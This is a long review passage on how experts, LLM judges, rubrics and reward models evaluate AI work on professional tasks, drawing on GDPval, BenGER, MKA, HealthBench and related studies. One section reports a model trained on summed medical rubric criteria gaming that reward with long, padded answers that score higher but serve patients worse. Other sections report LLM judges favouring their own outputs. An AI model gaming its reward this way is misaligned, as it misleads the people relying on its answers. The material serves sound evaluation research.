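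The researchers also found the mistakes through disagreements between the expert and the model, so they would have counted an answer as correct if both had made the same error. A shared error is unlikely in a long calculation with a precise numerical result, but more likely in professions where models and experts learned the same outdated rule from the same textbooks.

Some mismatches in *TheoPhysEval* weren't errors, because two of the prompts didn't fully specify which conventions to use and the right answer depended on that choice. Chandra and colleagues accepted every choice they saw in the agents' answers. Such cases are probably much more common in professional work, and repeating a calculation can't settle most of them. The table shows several reasons why two experts might disagree about which of two financial reports is better.

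| Reason | Example | How to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One expert doesn't notice that a total leaves out a month of sales | Point it out and ask again |
| Unclear request | The client didn't say whether to include planned new shops | Ask the client |
| Difference in practice | The reports use two methods of depreciation, both of which the rules allow | Find out which method the client's firm uses |
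| Taste | One expert likes charts and the other likes tables | Ask more people and record how they split |
| Nearly equal quality | Either report would serve the client equally well | Accept a tie |

An agreement of 71% could come from any mixture of these. Unclear requests probably explain only a small part of the disagreement in GDPval, since the graders rated 89% of the 220 tasks as well specified and 8% as underspecified. Taste and priorities are likely to matter more, because graders often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Two experts could therefore rank these models' work in opposite orders without either making a mistake, if one cares more about layout and the other about accuracy.

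Presentation affected the results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt instructing it to convert its documents to images, inspect them and correct any faults. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also included checks for correctness, so layout may not explain the whole increase. A client might reasonably care about formatting errors, but a win rate doesn't separate them from errors of substance.

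The right way to combine experts' verdicts also depends on why they disagree. A majority vote works well against random slips, but badly for errors that are hard to spot. Suppose each of three doctors has a 40% chance of noticing a dangerous drug interaction in an otherwise excellent treatment plan, and those who miss it prefer that plan. The chance that at least two notice is only 35%, so a majority vote rejects the dangerous plan less often than a single doctor would. But the chance that at least one notices is 78%. That doctor's written reason should count for more than the other two votes, because the other doctors can check it. GDPval's graders wrote detailed reasons, but its win rates don't use them.

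A majority vote can also mislead when experts disagree because their practices differ. If 70% of accountants use one of two permitted methods, a reward model trained on their votes will learn to prefer it even for firms that use the other. Adding the firm's method to the prompt would solve this. When experts differ in taste, a reward model needs the full split of votes, because discarding the minority's votes would make the preference look unanimous.

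### Why comparison is still useful

A big practical advantage of comparing two pieces of work is that experts don't need to agree on a scale. Suppose a strict lawyer would give two contracts 5 and 4 out of 10, and a generous one would give them 9 and 8. Their scores for each contract differ by 4 points, but they agree on which contract is better. To get comparable scores, the researchers would first have to train both lawyers to use the scale the same way. This would be especially difficult across 44 occupations, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a nursing handover and a property brochure to both deserve a 7.

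Experts can also consider qualities that a rubric omits because nobody thought to list them. Comparing work with a real deliverable gives them something concrete to judge against. For example, a report may seem thorough until the expert reads a second one that includes a risk the first one missed.

Win rates can also stay useful as models improve. If the leading models beat professionals nearly every time, their win rates would all be close to 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a stronger model could then replace the professional as the baseline. The new win rates would separate the leading models again, but they would no longer measure how models compare with human work.

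There is some evidence that GDPval results are related to how much businesses use the models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared 19 types of department and found that GPT-5.6's share of use tended to grow faster where its GDPval results had improved more. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With only 19 departments, the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be zero. Use also depends on price, habit and company policy, so even an excellent measure of quality might not predict it closely.

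The main weakness of a relative verdict would be easy to fix. An expert who has spent an hour comparing two deliverables could also record whether each is safe to use and how much harm its most serious error would cause. This would add a few minutes to each comparison. Experts would have to agree on what counts as safe, but that is much easier than agreeing on a full rating scale. Recording the same judgments for the professional's work would also show how many of a model's wins were over unusable work. Shortening the hour-long comparison itself is harder, and the time it takes is why OpenAI also built an automated grader.

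## Can an automated judge stand in for the experts?

An automated judge often ranks professional work much as experts do, but there is little evidence that it could replace them. The evidence is weakest for work by AI models, which is what developers most need to judge. Published agreement rates are easy to misread because they depend on how often the experts are right, which mistakes the experts and the judge share, and how researchers chose the cases.

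### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI built its automated grader for GDPval on GPT-5. Like the experts, the grader compares two deliverables for the same task and either picks one or declares a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues ran it three times and found that it agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

These figures leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader often couldn't grade them or was likely to grade them badly. The grader has no internet access, runs only Python, lacks some fonts, and is poor at processing sounds other than speech. Three of the excluded tasks are software projects that need languages other than Python.

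The grader agreed less with experts when it judged strong OpenAI models, partly because experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other when it judged models from other companies. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own responses.

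*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) measured this preference directly. Seven models each wrote data science projects and graded projects by all seven. On average, a model scored its own final version about 9 percentage points higher than the other models did. Every model both wrote and graded, so differences in how strictly they grade should largely cancel out.

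Such a bias does more harm than random errors, which shrink the gap between two models but usually leave the better one ahead. Suppose one model beats professionals 60% of the time and another 50%. A grader that makes random mistakes in a quarter of comparisons will measure 55% and 50%. If it also favours the weaker model by 8 points, it will give that model 58% and rank it above the better one. Adding more tasks won't correct the ranking.

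Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

### What does 66% agreement say about accuracy?

The grader's agreement with experts is only five points below the experts' agreement with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't convert these rates into accuracy, but a simple calculation can do it under three assumptions. Every comparison has a right verdict, nobody declares a tie, and graders make their mistakes independently. If two graders are right with probabilities p and q, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

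agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Agreement of 71% between experts then means that each is right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. If q is the probability that the automated grader is right, its 66% agreement with an expert gives 0.82q + 0.18(1 − q) = 0.66, so q is about 0.75. The grader would therefore be wrong in about 25% of comparisons, and an expert in about 18%.

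The gap between the grader and a panel of three experts is wider, since the panel's majority would be right about 92% of the time. Running the grader three times would help much less if it tends to repeat its mistakes.

The result changes a lot if the mistakes aren't independent. Suppose that in 10% of comparisons, all the experts prefer a polished report with a wrong total to a plainer one with the right total. The grader might make the same mistake or avoid it. The agreement rates are 71% and 66% in every row of this table.

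| Mistakes that all experts share | An expert is right | The grader is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 75% |
| 10% of comparisons, and the grader makes them too | 72% | 63% |
| 10% of comparisons, and the grader avoids them | 72% | 90% |

In the last two rows, the experts always agree on the 10%, so they need to agree on only 68% of the other comparisons to reach 71% overall. They are therefore right on about 80% of the other comparisons, or 72% of the total.

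The same two agreement rates could therefore come from a grader that is clearly worse than the experts or from one that is clearly better. An independent check, such as recalculating the total, would show which it is, but more votes from similar experts would not.

It also matters whether every comparison has a right verdict. Experts might instead agree 71% of the time because 42% of comparisons are clear and they choose at random on the rest. In that case, no judge could agree with an expert more than 71% of the time, and a grader that agrees 66% of the time would be getting 88% of the clear comparisons right.

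### Replacing one reviewer on a panel

Researchers can test whether an automated judge could replace one reviewer, instead of estimating its accuracy. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) did this for German law in *BenGER*. In a German law exam, students write a full solution to a case. They name the legal rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion.

The researchers took 45 solutions to 15 new cases. People working without AI wrote 15, people using AI wrote 15, and AI models wrote 15. Three reviewers graded each solution blind on a scale from 0 to 100. The person who had created the case also graded each solution on that scale, but not blind. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same list of criteria and had a reference solution.

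On average, the judge's scores almost equalled the reviewers'. They were 0.01 points lower for the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI, and 0.47 points lower for the 15 that models wrote. But the averages are this close because large errors in both directions cancel out. The judge's score for a single solution differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points for people's solutions and 13.1 points for models' solutions. Since 50 points is a pass, an error of that size can easily change whether a solution passes.

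The reviewers also differed widely from each other. The highest and lowest of the three scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so one reviewer might give 45, a fail, where another gives 69. Such gaps are common in German law grading. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

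When reviewers disagree this much, a judge can be 11 points away from their average and still do as well as a typical reviewer. Nagl and colleagues checked this with a test that Calderon and colleagues designed:

1. Set one reviewer aside.
2. For each solution that this reviewer graded, see whether the reviewer or the judge came closer to the other reviewers' scores.
3. Work out how much more often the reviewer came closer, in percentage points.
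4. Count the judge as a replacement for this reviewer if the data show that the reviewer's advantage is less than 15 points. A judge can therefore succeed even if it is slightly worse.
5. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it could replace at least half of them.

In another version, the case creator's grade replaces the other reviewers' scores as the reference, and the allowed advantage is 20 points. GPT-5.4-mini passed on people's solutions, where it could replace three of the five reviewers (a winning rate of 0.60), but it could replace none on models' solutions (0.00). The results were the same when the other reviewers were the reference.

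Both results are uncertain. Nagl and colleagues note that the test needs 50 to 100 solutions per reviewer, but each reviewer had graded only 14 to 21 solutions by people and 7 to 11 by models. With so few of the models' solutions graded, a judge has to come closer than the reviewer on nearly every one to count as a replacement. Claude Opus 4.7 came closer than one reviewer on seven of nine, which wasn't enough. The pass on people's solutions is no more certain, since the margin of error for every judge tested extends below 0.5.

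Still, a lack of data doesn't explain the whole failure. GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat one of the reviewers on only one of 11 solutions written by models. Its correlation with the reviewers' average also fell from 0.76 on people's solutions to 0.64 on models' solutions. The other five judges also failed on models' solutions. GPT-5.4-mini may rely too much on the reference solution, because many of its disagreements with reviewers were about results that a solution had reached by different reasoning.

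The judge was much more consistent than the reviewers. When the researchers ran it three times on the same models' solutions, its scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The reviewers' range of 23.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 points if their scores follow a normal distribution. This consistency doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because it could misread a legal rule the same way every time.

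### Scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected far more expert judgments. They had language models propose hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each paper's authors then rated five of the hypotheses from 1 to 9 on qualities such as novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The 5,259 scientists who took part provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

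Three LLM judges rated hypotheses with the same instructions and scale. Their ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality, mainly because the judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

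Bao and colleagues also paired hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The table shows how often each scorer chose the one the scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, an LLM judge with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a released reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
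| Reward model trained on the biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Reward model trained on the social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The researchers tested three released reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the Skywork model did best. The LLM judge's scores below 50% probably come from tied ratings. When LLM judges compared two hypotheses directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

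Bao and colleagues trained their reward models from Qwen3-14B, a general language model, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin that grew with the gap between the scientist's two ratings. As with stories, training on the right kind of comparison mattered far more than a high score on a general benchmark. Models trained on a single quality judged the others badly. Those trained only on novelty, for instance, were right about feasibility 41% to 49% of the time.

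Bao and colleagues say their reward models exceed the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%. That figure comes from reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, not from ratings of these hypotheses. Two scientists judging a hypothesis in their own specialty might agree more or less often. The study doesn't measure how often they would, because each scientist in the survey rated hypotheses about their own paper.

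The scientists' ratings aren't neutral either. The scientists knew the hypotheses came from AI, and they rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true. A reward model trained on these ratings may therefore learn to favour familiar ideas.

LLM judges had a different bias: they rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.7 and 4.4. Bao and colleagues found no support for this preference in the expert ratings. They warn that a judge may agree with the model it is judging because both learned the same assumptions from similar training data.

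### When a judge seems to beat the experts

Some researchers report that an automated judge agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. The way they select cases can produce this result even if the judge is no better than the experts. Suppose they include only comparisons on which two experts gave opposite verdicts. The experts then agree 0% of the time, while the judge agrees with exactly one of them on each comparison. Its average agreement with the two experts is therefore 50%, even if it picks at random.

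He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in real ratings. In one of their datasets, three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of computer code from 1 to 5. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

When all three human raters gave different ratings for how well a description covered the code, their agreement was close to 0. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. In both languages, this was 0.43 higher than a single rater's agreement with the others.

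He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater, selected the descriptions on which the other two disagreed, and repeated the comparison. The held-out person also appeared to beat the human raters, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on these descriptions was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. The held-out raters came from the same group as the others, so their lead has to come from how the descriptions were selected. Selecting descriptions on which two raters disagreed picks out cases where at least one of them made a mistake, regardless of whether the third did.

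Pooling the human ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. Researchers often measure the judge's agreement with the median of several people's ratings, but measure the people's agreement with one another. The median is easier to agree with because it evens out individual errors. In a dataset where nine students rated how readable code was, the judge's agreement with the median was 0.28, and the students' agreement with each other was 0.23. But a single student's agreement with the median of the other eight was 0.40, higher than the judge's, although the dataset is too small to rule out chance.

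With this fairer comparison, the best judge from each original study scored below the human raters on all three datasets. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better. Even when all three raters gave a description the same coverage rating, these models' agreement with that rating was only 0.52 to 0.68, so disagreement among the raters can't explain those errors.

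GDPval's figures avoid the pooling problem because both rates compare one grader with one expert. In BenGER, the judge's correlation of 0.76 is with the average of three reviewers, so it shouldn't be compared with the correlation between two individual reviewers. The replacement test is fairer because it measures the judge and the reviewer against the same people.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. They conclude that GPT-5.5 follows the expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does, but results from such a small study need careful interpretation.

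They don't say that they chose the pairs for disagreement, so there is no direct sign of a selection effect. But with only ten pairs, chance could produce the same result. If the experts happened to make more mistakes than usual on these pairs, their agreement with each other would fall more than the judge's agreement with them.

The margin of error for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes 58%. The judge's choice on a single pair can also move its agreement rate by 6 points when four of the five experts prefer the same report.

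The data fit both a judge that is worse than an expert and one that is almost perfect. If experts agree with each other 58% of the time and make independent mistakes, then by the accuracy formula each is right 70% of the time. A judge that agrees with them 68% of the time would be right 95% of the time, but one that agrees 54% of the time would be right only 60% of the time.

Artiles and colleagues also report that the judge matched the majority of the five experts on eight of the ten pairs. That rate is much higher than 58%, but it measures agreement with a single label pooled from five votes. The published rates fit only two patterns of votes, in which an average expert sides with the majority 72% or 76% of the time. Those figures are slightly raised because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, but the judge's lead over the average expert is still less than one pair out of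 ten.

### The right order at the wrong level

A judge can rank work well and still score it far too high or too low. Alexander had seven models grade 56 projects that third-year statistics students had written and teaching assistants had already marked. The scores cover 22 criteria worth 100 points in total.

| Grader | Correlation with teaching assistants | Average difference from their marks |
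|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.74 | −41.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.71 | −21.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.70 | −40.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | −10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.68 | −26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | −48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | 0.46 | −6.3 |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the projects in the order closest to the teaching assistants' but marked them 41 points lower. A project that the assistants gave 80 would typically get about 39 from Opus and fail if the pass mark were 50. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were the closest to the assistants' on average, but it was the worst at ranking the projects. A teacher who wanted to find the best project would do better with Opus, but neither model could safely decide who passes.

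The teaching assistants' marks aren't necessarily at the right level. They may have been generous to students who were still learning, and the models used a slightly different version of the criteria. Adding 41 points to every Opus score would raise the average to the assistants' without changing the order, but a teacher would need some human marks to know how much to add.

One correction may not suit all the work, either. In BenGER, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored people's solutions 6.8 points above the reviewers' average and models' solutions 18.2 points above it. If reviewers thought a person's solution and a model's solution equally good, this judge would typically put the model's about 11 points ahead, so its bias can change rankings as well as scores. GPT-5.4-mini did not favor models' solutions on average, so the choice of judge could determine whether AI seems to outperform people.

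The choice of judge also affected how many solutions passed. Nagl and colleagues had six judges score solutions by 12 AI systems. The judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order; the main judge's ranking correlated with the others' at 0.92 to 0.97. But the share of solutions with at least 50 points ranged from 58% to 88% depending on the judge.

A judge that ranks work correctly and scores it at the right level on average can still miss a serious mistake. Alexander made copies of a finished project, planted one error in each, and had every model grade each copy three times. When made-up data was described as downloaded, six models gave the project zero, as the instructions required, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave it 100%. When the headline result was wrong, the average score fell only from 95% to 92%, and Claude Opus 5.5's score stayed at 82%.

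A drop of three points is smaller than the usual difference between two gradings of the same project, which was almost four points. The small drop may be partly due to the grading scheme rather than the models. The scheme had 26 criteria worth a total of 108 points, so a model that detected the false headline might have deducted only a few points for it.

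## Do task-specific criteria and specialist reward models judge professional work better?

An automated judge given written criteria for a task can check professional work almost as reliably as experts can, but only the parts that the criteria cover. Using such criteria as a training reward can make a language model's responses worse. Reward models specialised in law have so far done about as well as a good general one.

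### Telling the scorer what matters

Prompt-aware training adapts a reward model to the prompt by changing its loss function. Developers can also keep the loss function unchanged and give the scorer criteria for a good response to each prompt.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues studied preferences that depend on unstated circumstances, which they call context. If the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", a physicist wants an account of how light scatters, while a comparison with a flashlight suits a five-year-old better. A reward model that receives only the question has to score the responses based on an assumption about who is asking.

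It can go wrong at either step. Let d(c) be the true score gap between two responses in the actual context c, m(c) the gap the model would predict if it knew that context, and m(g) the gap it predicts for the context it guessed. Then

|d(c) − m(g)| ≤ |d(c) − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

The first term on the right is the error in judging, and the second is the error from using the wrong context. Suppose a child is asking, and the flashlight answer should score 2 points higher. Given that context, the model would score it 1.5 points higher. Without it, the model scores the answer 1 point lower, as if a physicist were asking. The error in judging is 0.5 and the error from the wrong context is 2.5, for a total of 3. Stating that a child is asking would remove the 2.5-point error.

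Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on the context. One example is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, where one criterion favours an essay with nutritional facts and history and the other favours one on the economics of the food industry. Without the criterion, a reward model with seven billion parameters chose correctly 51.0% of the time, which is about chance. With the criterion, it chose correctly 86.7% of the time, and after training on such examples, 98.5%. The examples are easy, though, because the researchers designed them so that the criterion would determine which response was better.

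Training on general preferences alone can make a model worse at following a stated criterion. Jin and colleagues, whose benchmark attaches a written criterion to every pair, trained a scalar reward model on 248,000 pairs of general preferences and 69,000 pairs with criteria. It judged 75.3% of the benchmark's text pairs correctly, choosing between the first response, the second and a tie. When trained without the pairs with criteria, it judged 54.9% correctly, compared with 61.4% for the underlying language model used as a judge before this training. A likely reason is that the response people usually prefer is often not the one the criterion favours.

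### Turning a judgement into checks

A rubric turns one open-ended judgement into many closed-ended checks. Deciding whether a report on solar panels for council buildings is good takes judgement, but anyone who has the answer can check whether the report identifies the city on an unlabelled map as Nottingham.

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 200 professional tasks that depend on images such as blueprints, charts and X-rays. Experts from 83 occupations wrote the tasks, and a second expert in the same job reviewed each one. For each task, the expert who wrote it spent three to eight hours collecting the files, producing a reference solution and writing the rubric. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 5, and the score is the share of the total weight that the work earns.

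The automated rater is GPT-6 Luna, which can open the finished files, look at the pages and inspect spreadsheet formulas. It doesn't receive the files that came with the task, because each criterion already states the expected value or property. The rater therefore only has to compare the work with an expert's answer instead of solving the task itself.

To test the rater, three experts graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks, criterion by criterion. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8% of criteria, and the rater agreed with an expert on 96.2%. Random verdicts with the same pass rates would agree 57.6% of the time, so the rater is 91% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Singh and colleagues attribute the experts' near-unanimity to the criteria being factual. GDPval's experts, who compared whole deliverables, agreed with each other only 71% of the time by the same formula, though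 on different tasks.

The rater was more likely to be too lenient than too strict. It passed 7.1% of the criteria the experts had failed and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. It sometimes gave credit when the right value appeared somewhere in the work but the final answer was different. Its overall error rate of 3.8% would mean about three wrong verdicts in a rubric of 71 criteria. These errors had little effect on the scores for whole tasks, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' scores. The test covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so the rater may be less accurate on minor ones.

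Singh and colleagues also graded Gemini 4 Carbon's work on GDPval against rubrics that experts had written for those tasks. The model scored 88.1% with a tool for viewing images and 88.2% without it. They say the tool made little difference because the important information in GDPval's files is in text and spreadsheets. But experts who compared GDPval deliverables side by side often objected to the formatting, which is hard to check without looking at the pages. The scores may also be close because the rubrics give little weight to appearance.

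### What the rubric writer has to foresee

Agreement on whether work meets the criteria doesn't show that the criteria are right. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 615 questions from business school cases. A language model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model judge graded responses against it.

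To check this method, three people experienced in grading business school work each wrote their own rubric for a question and used it to grade a response before seeing the automated rubric or score. For the ten responses that all three graded, the correlation between human and automated scores was only 0.54.

The human graders also disagreed. For one response, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Overall, human scores were within 10 points of each other 47% of the time, and the automated score was within 10 points of a human score 40% of the time. The graders' rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two rubrics for the same question typically differed in length by three or four criteria.

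Ten responses are too few for a precise correlation, but the contrast with MKA is informative. MKA's graders all used one rubric, while these graders each decided what to require. When graders share a rubric, they apply its author's standard of good work, even though experts may still disagree about what that standard should be.

The graders later rated every automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of cases they thought the automated score was at least as good as their own. This is somewhat reassuring, but people can easily accept a finished rubric without noticing what it lacks. Rubrics that are all acceptable can also give the same response very different scores.

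A good rubric can catch omissions that comparing answers can miss. For DAYJOB's question about selling a condo, a criterion requiring the August 2027 deadline would catch answers that left it out, even if all of them did. This works only if the rubric writer thought to include the deadline.

Other problems are harder to list in advance. A lawyer may reach a sound result in a way the rubric writer didn't consider. A contract might meet all 20 criteria but contain an invented clause that makes it worthless. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that rubric grading generally doesn't check for false or unsupported statements outside the checklist.

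A rubric writer also has to decide how the criteria combine. In the business benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met an average of 88.4% of the criteria per question, but it met all of them on only 49.6% of questions. An answer that meets 88% of its criteria could be a good draft or a useless one, depending on what is missing. In MKA, 29.5% of criteria depend on earlier ones, such as a conclusion based on a measurement, but all criteria are scored as if they were independent.

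### Physicians' criteria in medicine

The best-known rubrics for professional advice come from HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unhelpful content. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the highest possible total.

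Many of these criteria need more judgement than those in MKA. For example, two physicians may disagree about whether a response states the need for emergency care clearly enough. Arora and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 34 criteria that groups of physicians had agreed were important. They compared its grades with physicians' judgements of whether responses met the criteria.

GPT-4.1 got a macro F1 score of 0.71, where a perfect grader would score 1. This measure gives equal weight to finding the responses that meet a criterion and finding those that don't. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas, so it was about as good as an individual physician at applying these criteria, though applying them took considerable judgment.

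A successor, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), by Hicks and colleagues, evaluates models on real chats with clinicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of the effects of using medical rubrics as a training reward, describes it as one of the recent evaluations that penalise longer answers.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical prompts with rubrics from a public collection. An LLM judge checked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. A different judge then measured the trained model's coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is its score on the criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training.

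After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and responses became about four times as long. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Two LLM judges without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

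The cause lies mainly in how the reward combines the criteria. If criterion i has a positive weight wᵢ, and sᵢ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Meeting criterion i adds wᵢ / Σ wᵢ to the score, whatever else the response contains. A reminder to drink fluids can therefore add as much as the right decision about emergency care, and it is much easier to write. A response that gets the decision wrong can also recover the lost points with two or three such reminders. Since extra material doesn't lower the score unless a criterion penalises it, training favours long answers that mention everything a rubric might include.

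Before training the model, the researchers confirmed this by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. They compared the ordinary sum with two versions of a reward that groups the criteria.

| Edit to the answer | Criteria added up | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
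| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved all three rewards by about 1 point, so the ordinary reward hardly reflected the loss of the key advice. Naming one more item raised that reward eight times as much as deleting the advice lowered it.

ProRubric, the researchers' proposed method, uses a language model to sort the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if, for example, the response would delay urgent care.

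Suppose a group has five criteria, and the response has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the first four. Meeting the fifth then adds 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the response is certain to fail one of the first four, meeting the fifth adds nothing. Including easy reminders therefore can't make up for a wrong decision judged in the same group.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
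|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the responses by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Grouping the criteria without rewording them reversed about a third of the decline. A judge that read the whole list of criteria and gave a single score did about as well as ProRubric, which suggests the main problem is scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

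In another run, the researchers tracked appropriateness on 300 prompts during training. With the ordinary sum, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. ProRubric slowed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. It still adds up the points for different groups, so extra material can still raise a response's score. Responses from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

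The untrained model scores high on appropriateness partly because its cautious answers leave out much of what the rubrics require. But the same model improved on both measures when the researchers trained it to copy example responses from the rubric collection, without reinforcement learning. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score to 35.1, slightly above ProRubric's 34.7. However, its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while with ProRubric it was almost unchanged at 65.1%.

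The effect of adding up criteria varies by field. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often require only that a response mention something, so they are easy to satisfy with a phrase. All these figures come from LLM judges, so they show that the two sets of criteria diverge but don't measure how physicians would rate the trained model's answers.

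### Reward models for legal writing

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train reward models for Chinese law. With the help of legal experts, they divided response quality into style, elements and reasoning. A formula scores style by comparing the response with real court judgments on five features, including vocabulary and sentence length. An LLM judge scores the elements, which are the parties, facts, statutes and decision. A set of rules or an LLM judge checks whether the reasoning steps are complete, correct, in order and free of repetition.

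Rubric scores often tie, as they did in QUEST. Two analyses that name the right parties, facts, statutes and decision may get the same total even if one explains the facts much better.

To get finer distinctions, Cai and colleagues had five language models answer each question, scored the answers with the rubric, and paired answers with different scores. They then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a separate reward model for each aspect of quality. A reward model can output any number, so it rarely gives two responses the same score.

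The next table compares these specialist models with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model of the same size. The style figures are how often each scorer chose an authentic legal text over a machine-written one. For elements and reasoning, each scorer picked one of five responses, and the figures are the average quality of its picks on separate legal tests.

| Scorer | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
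|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Specialist reward model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| General reward model | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The specialist models did better than the rubrics that produced their training labels, but they performed about the same as the general model, which did slightly better on elements. Specialist training may need more data, since the elements model learned from only 2,244 pairs. Combining the three specialists into one model lowered the style result to 69.8 and the reasoning result to 46.8.

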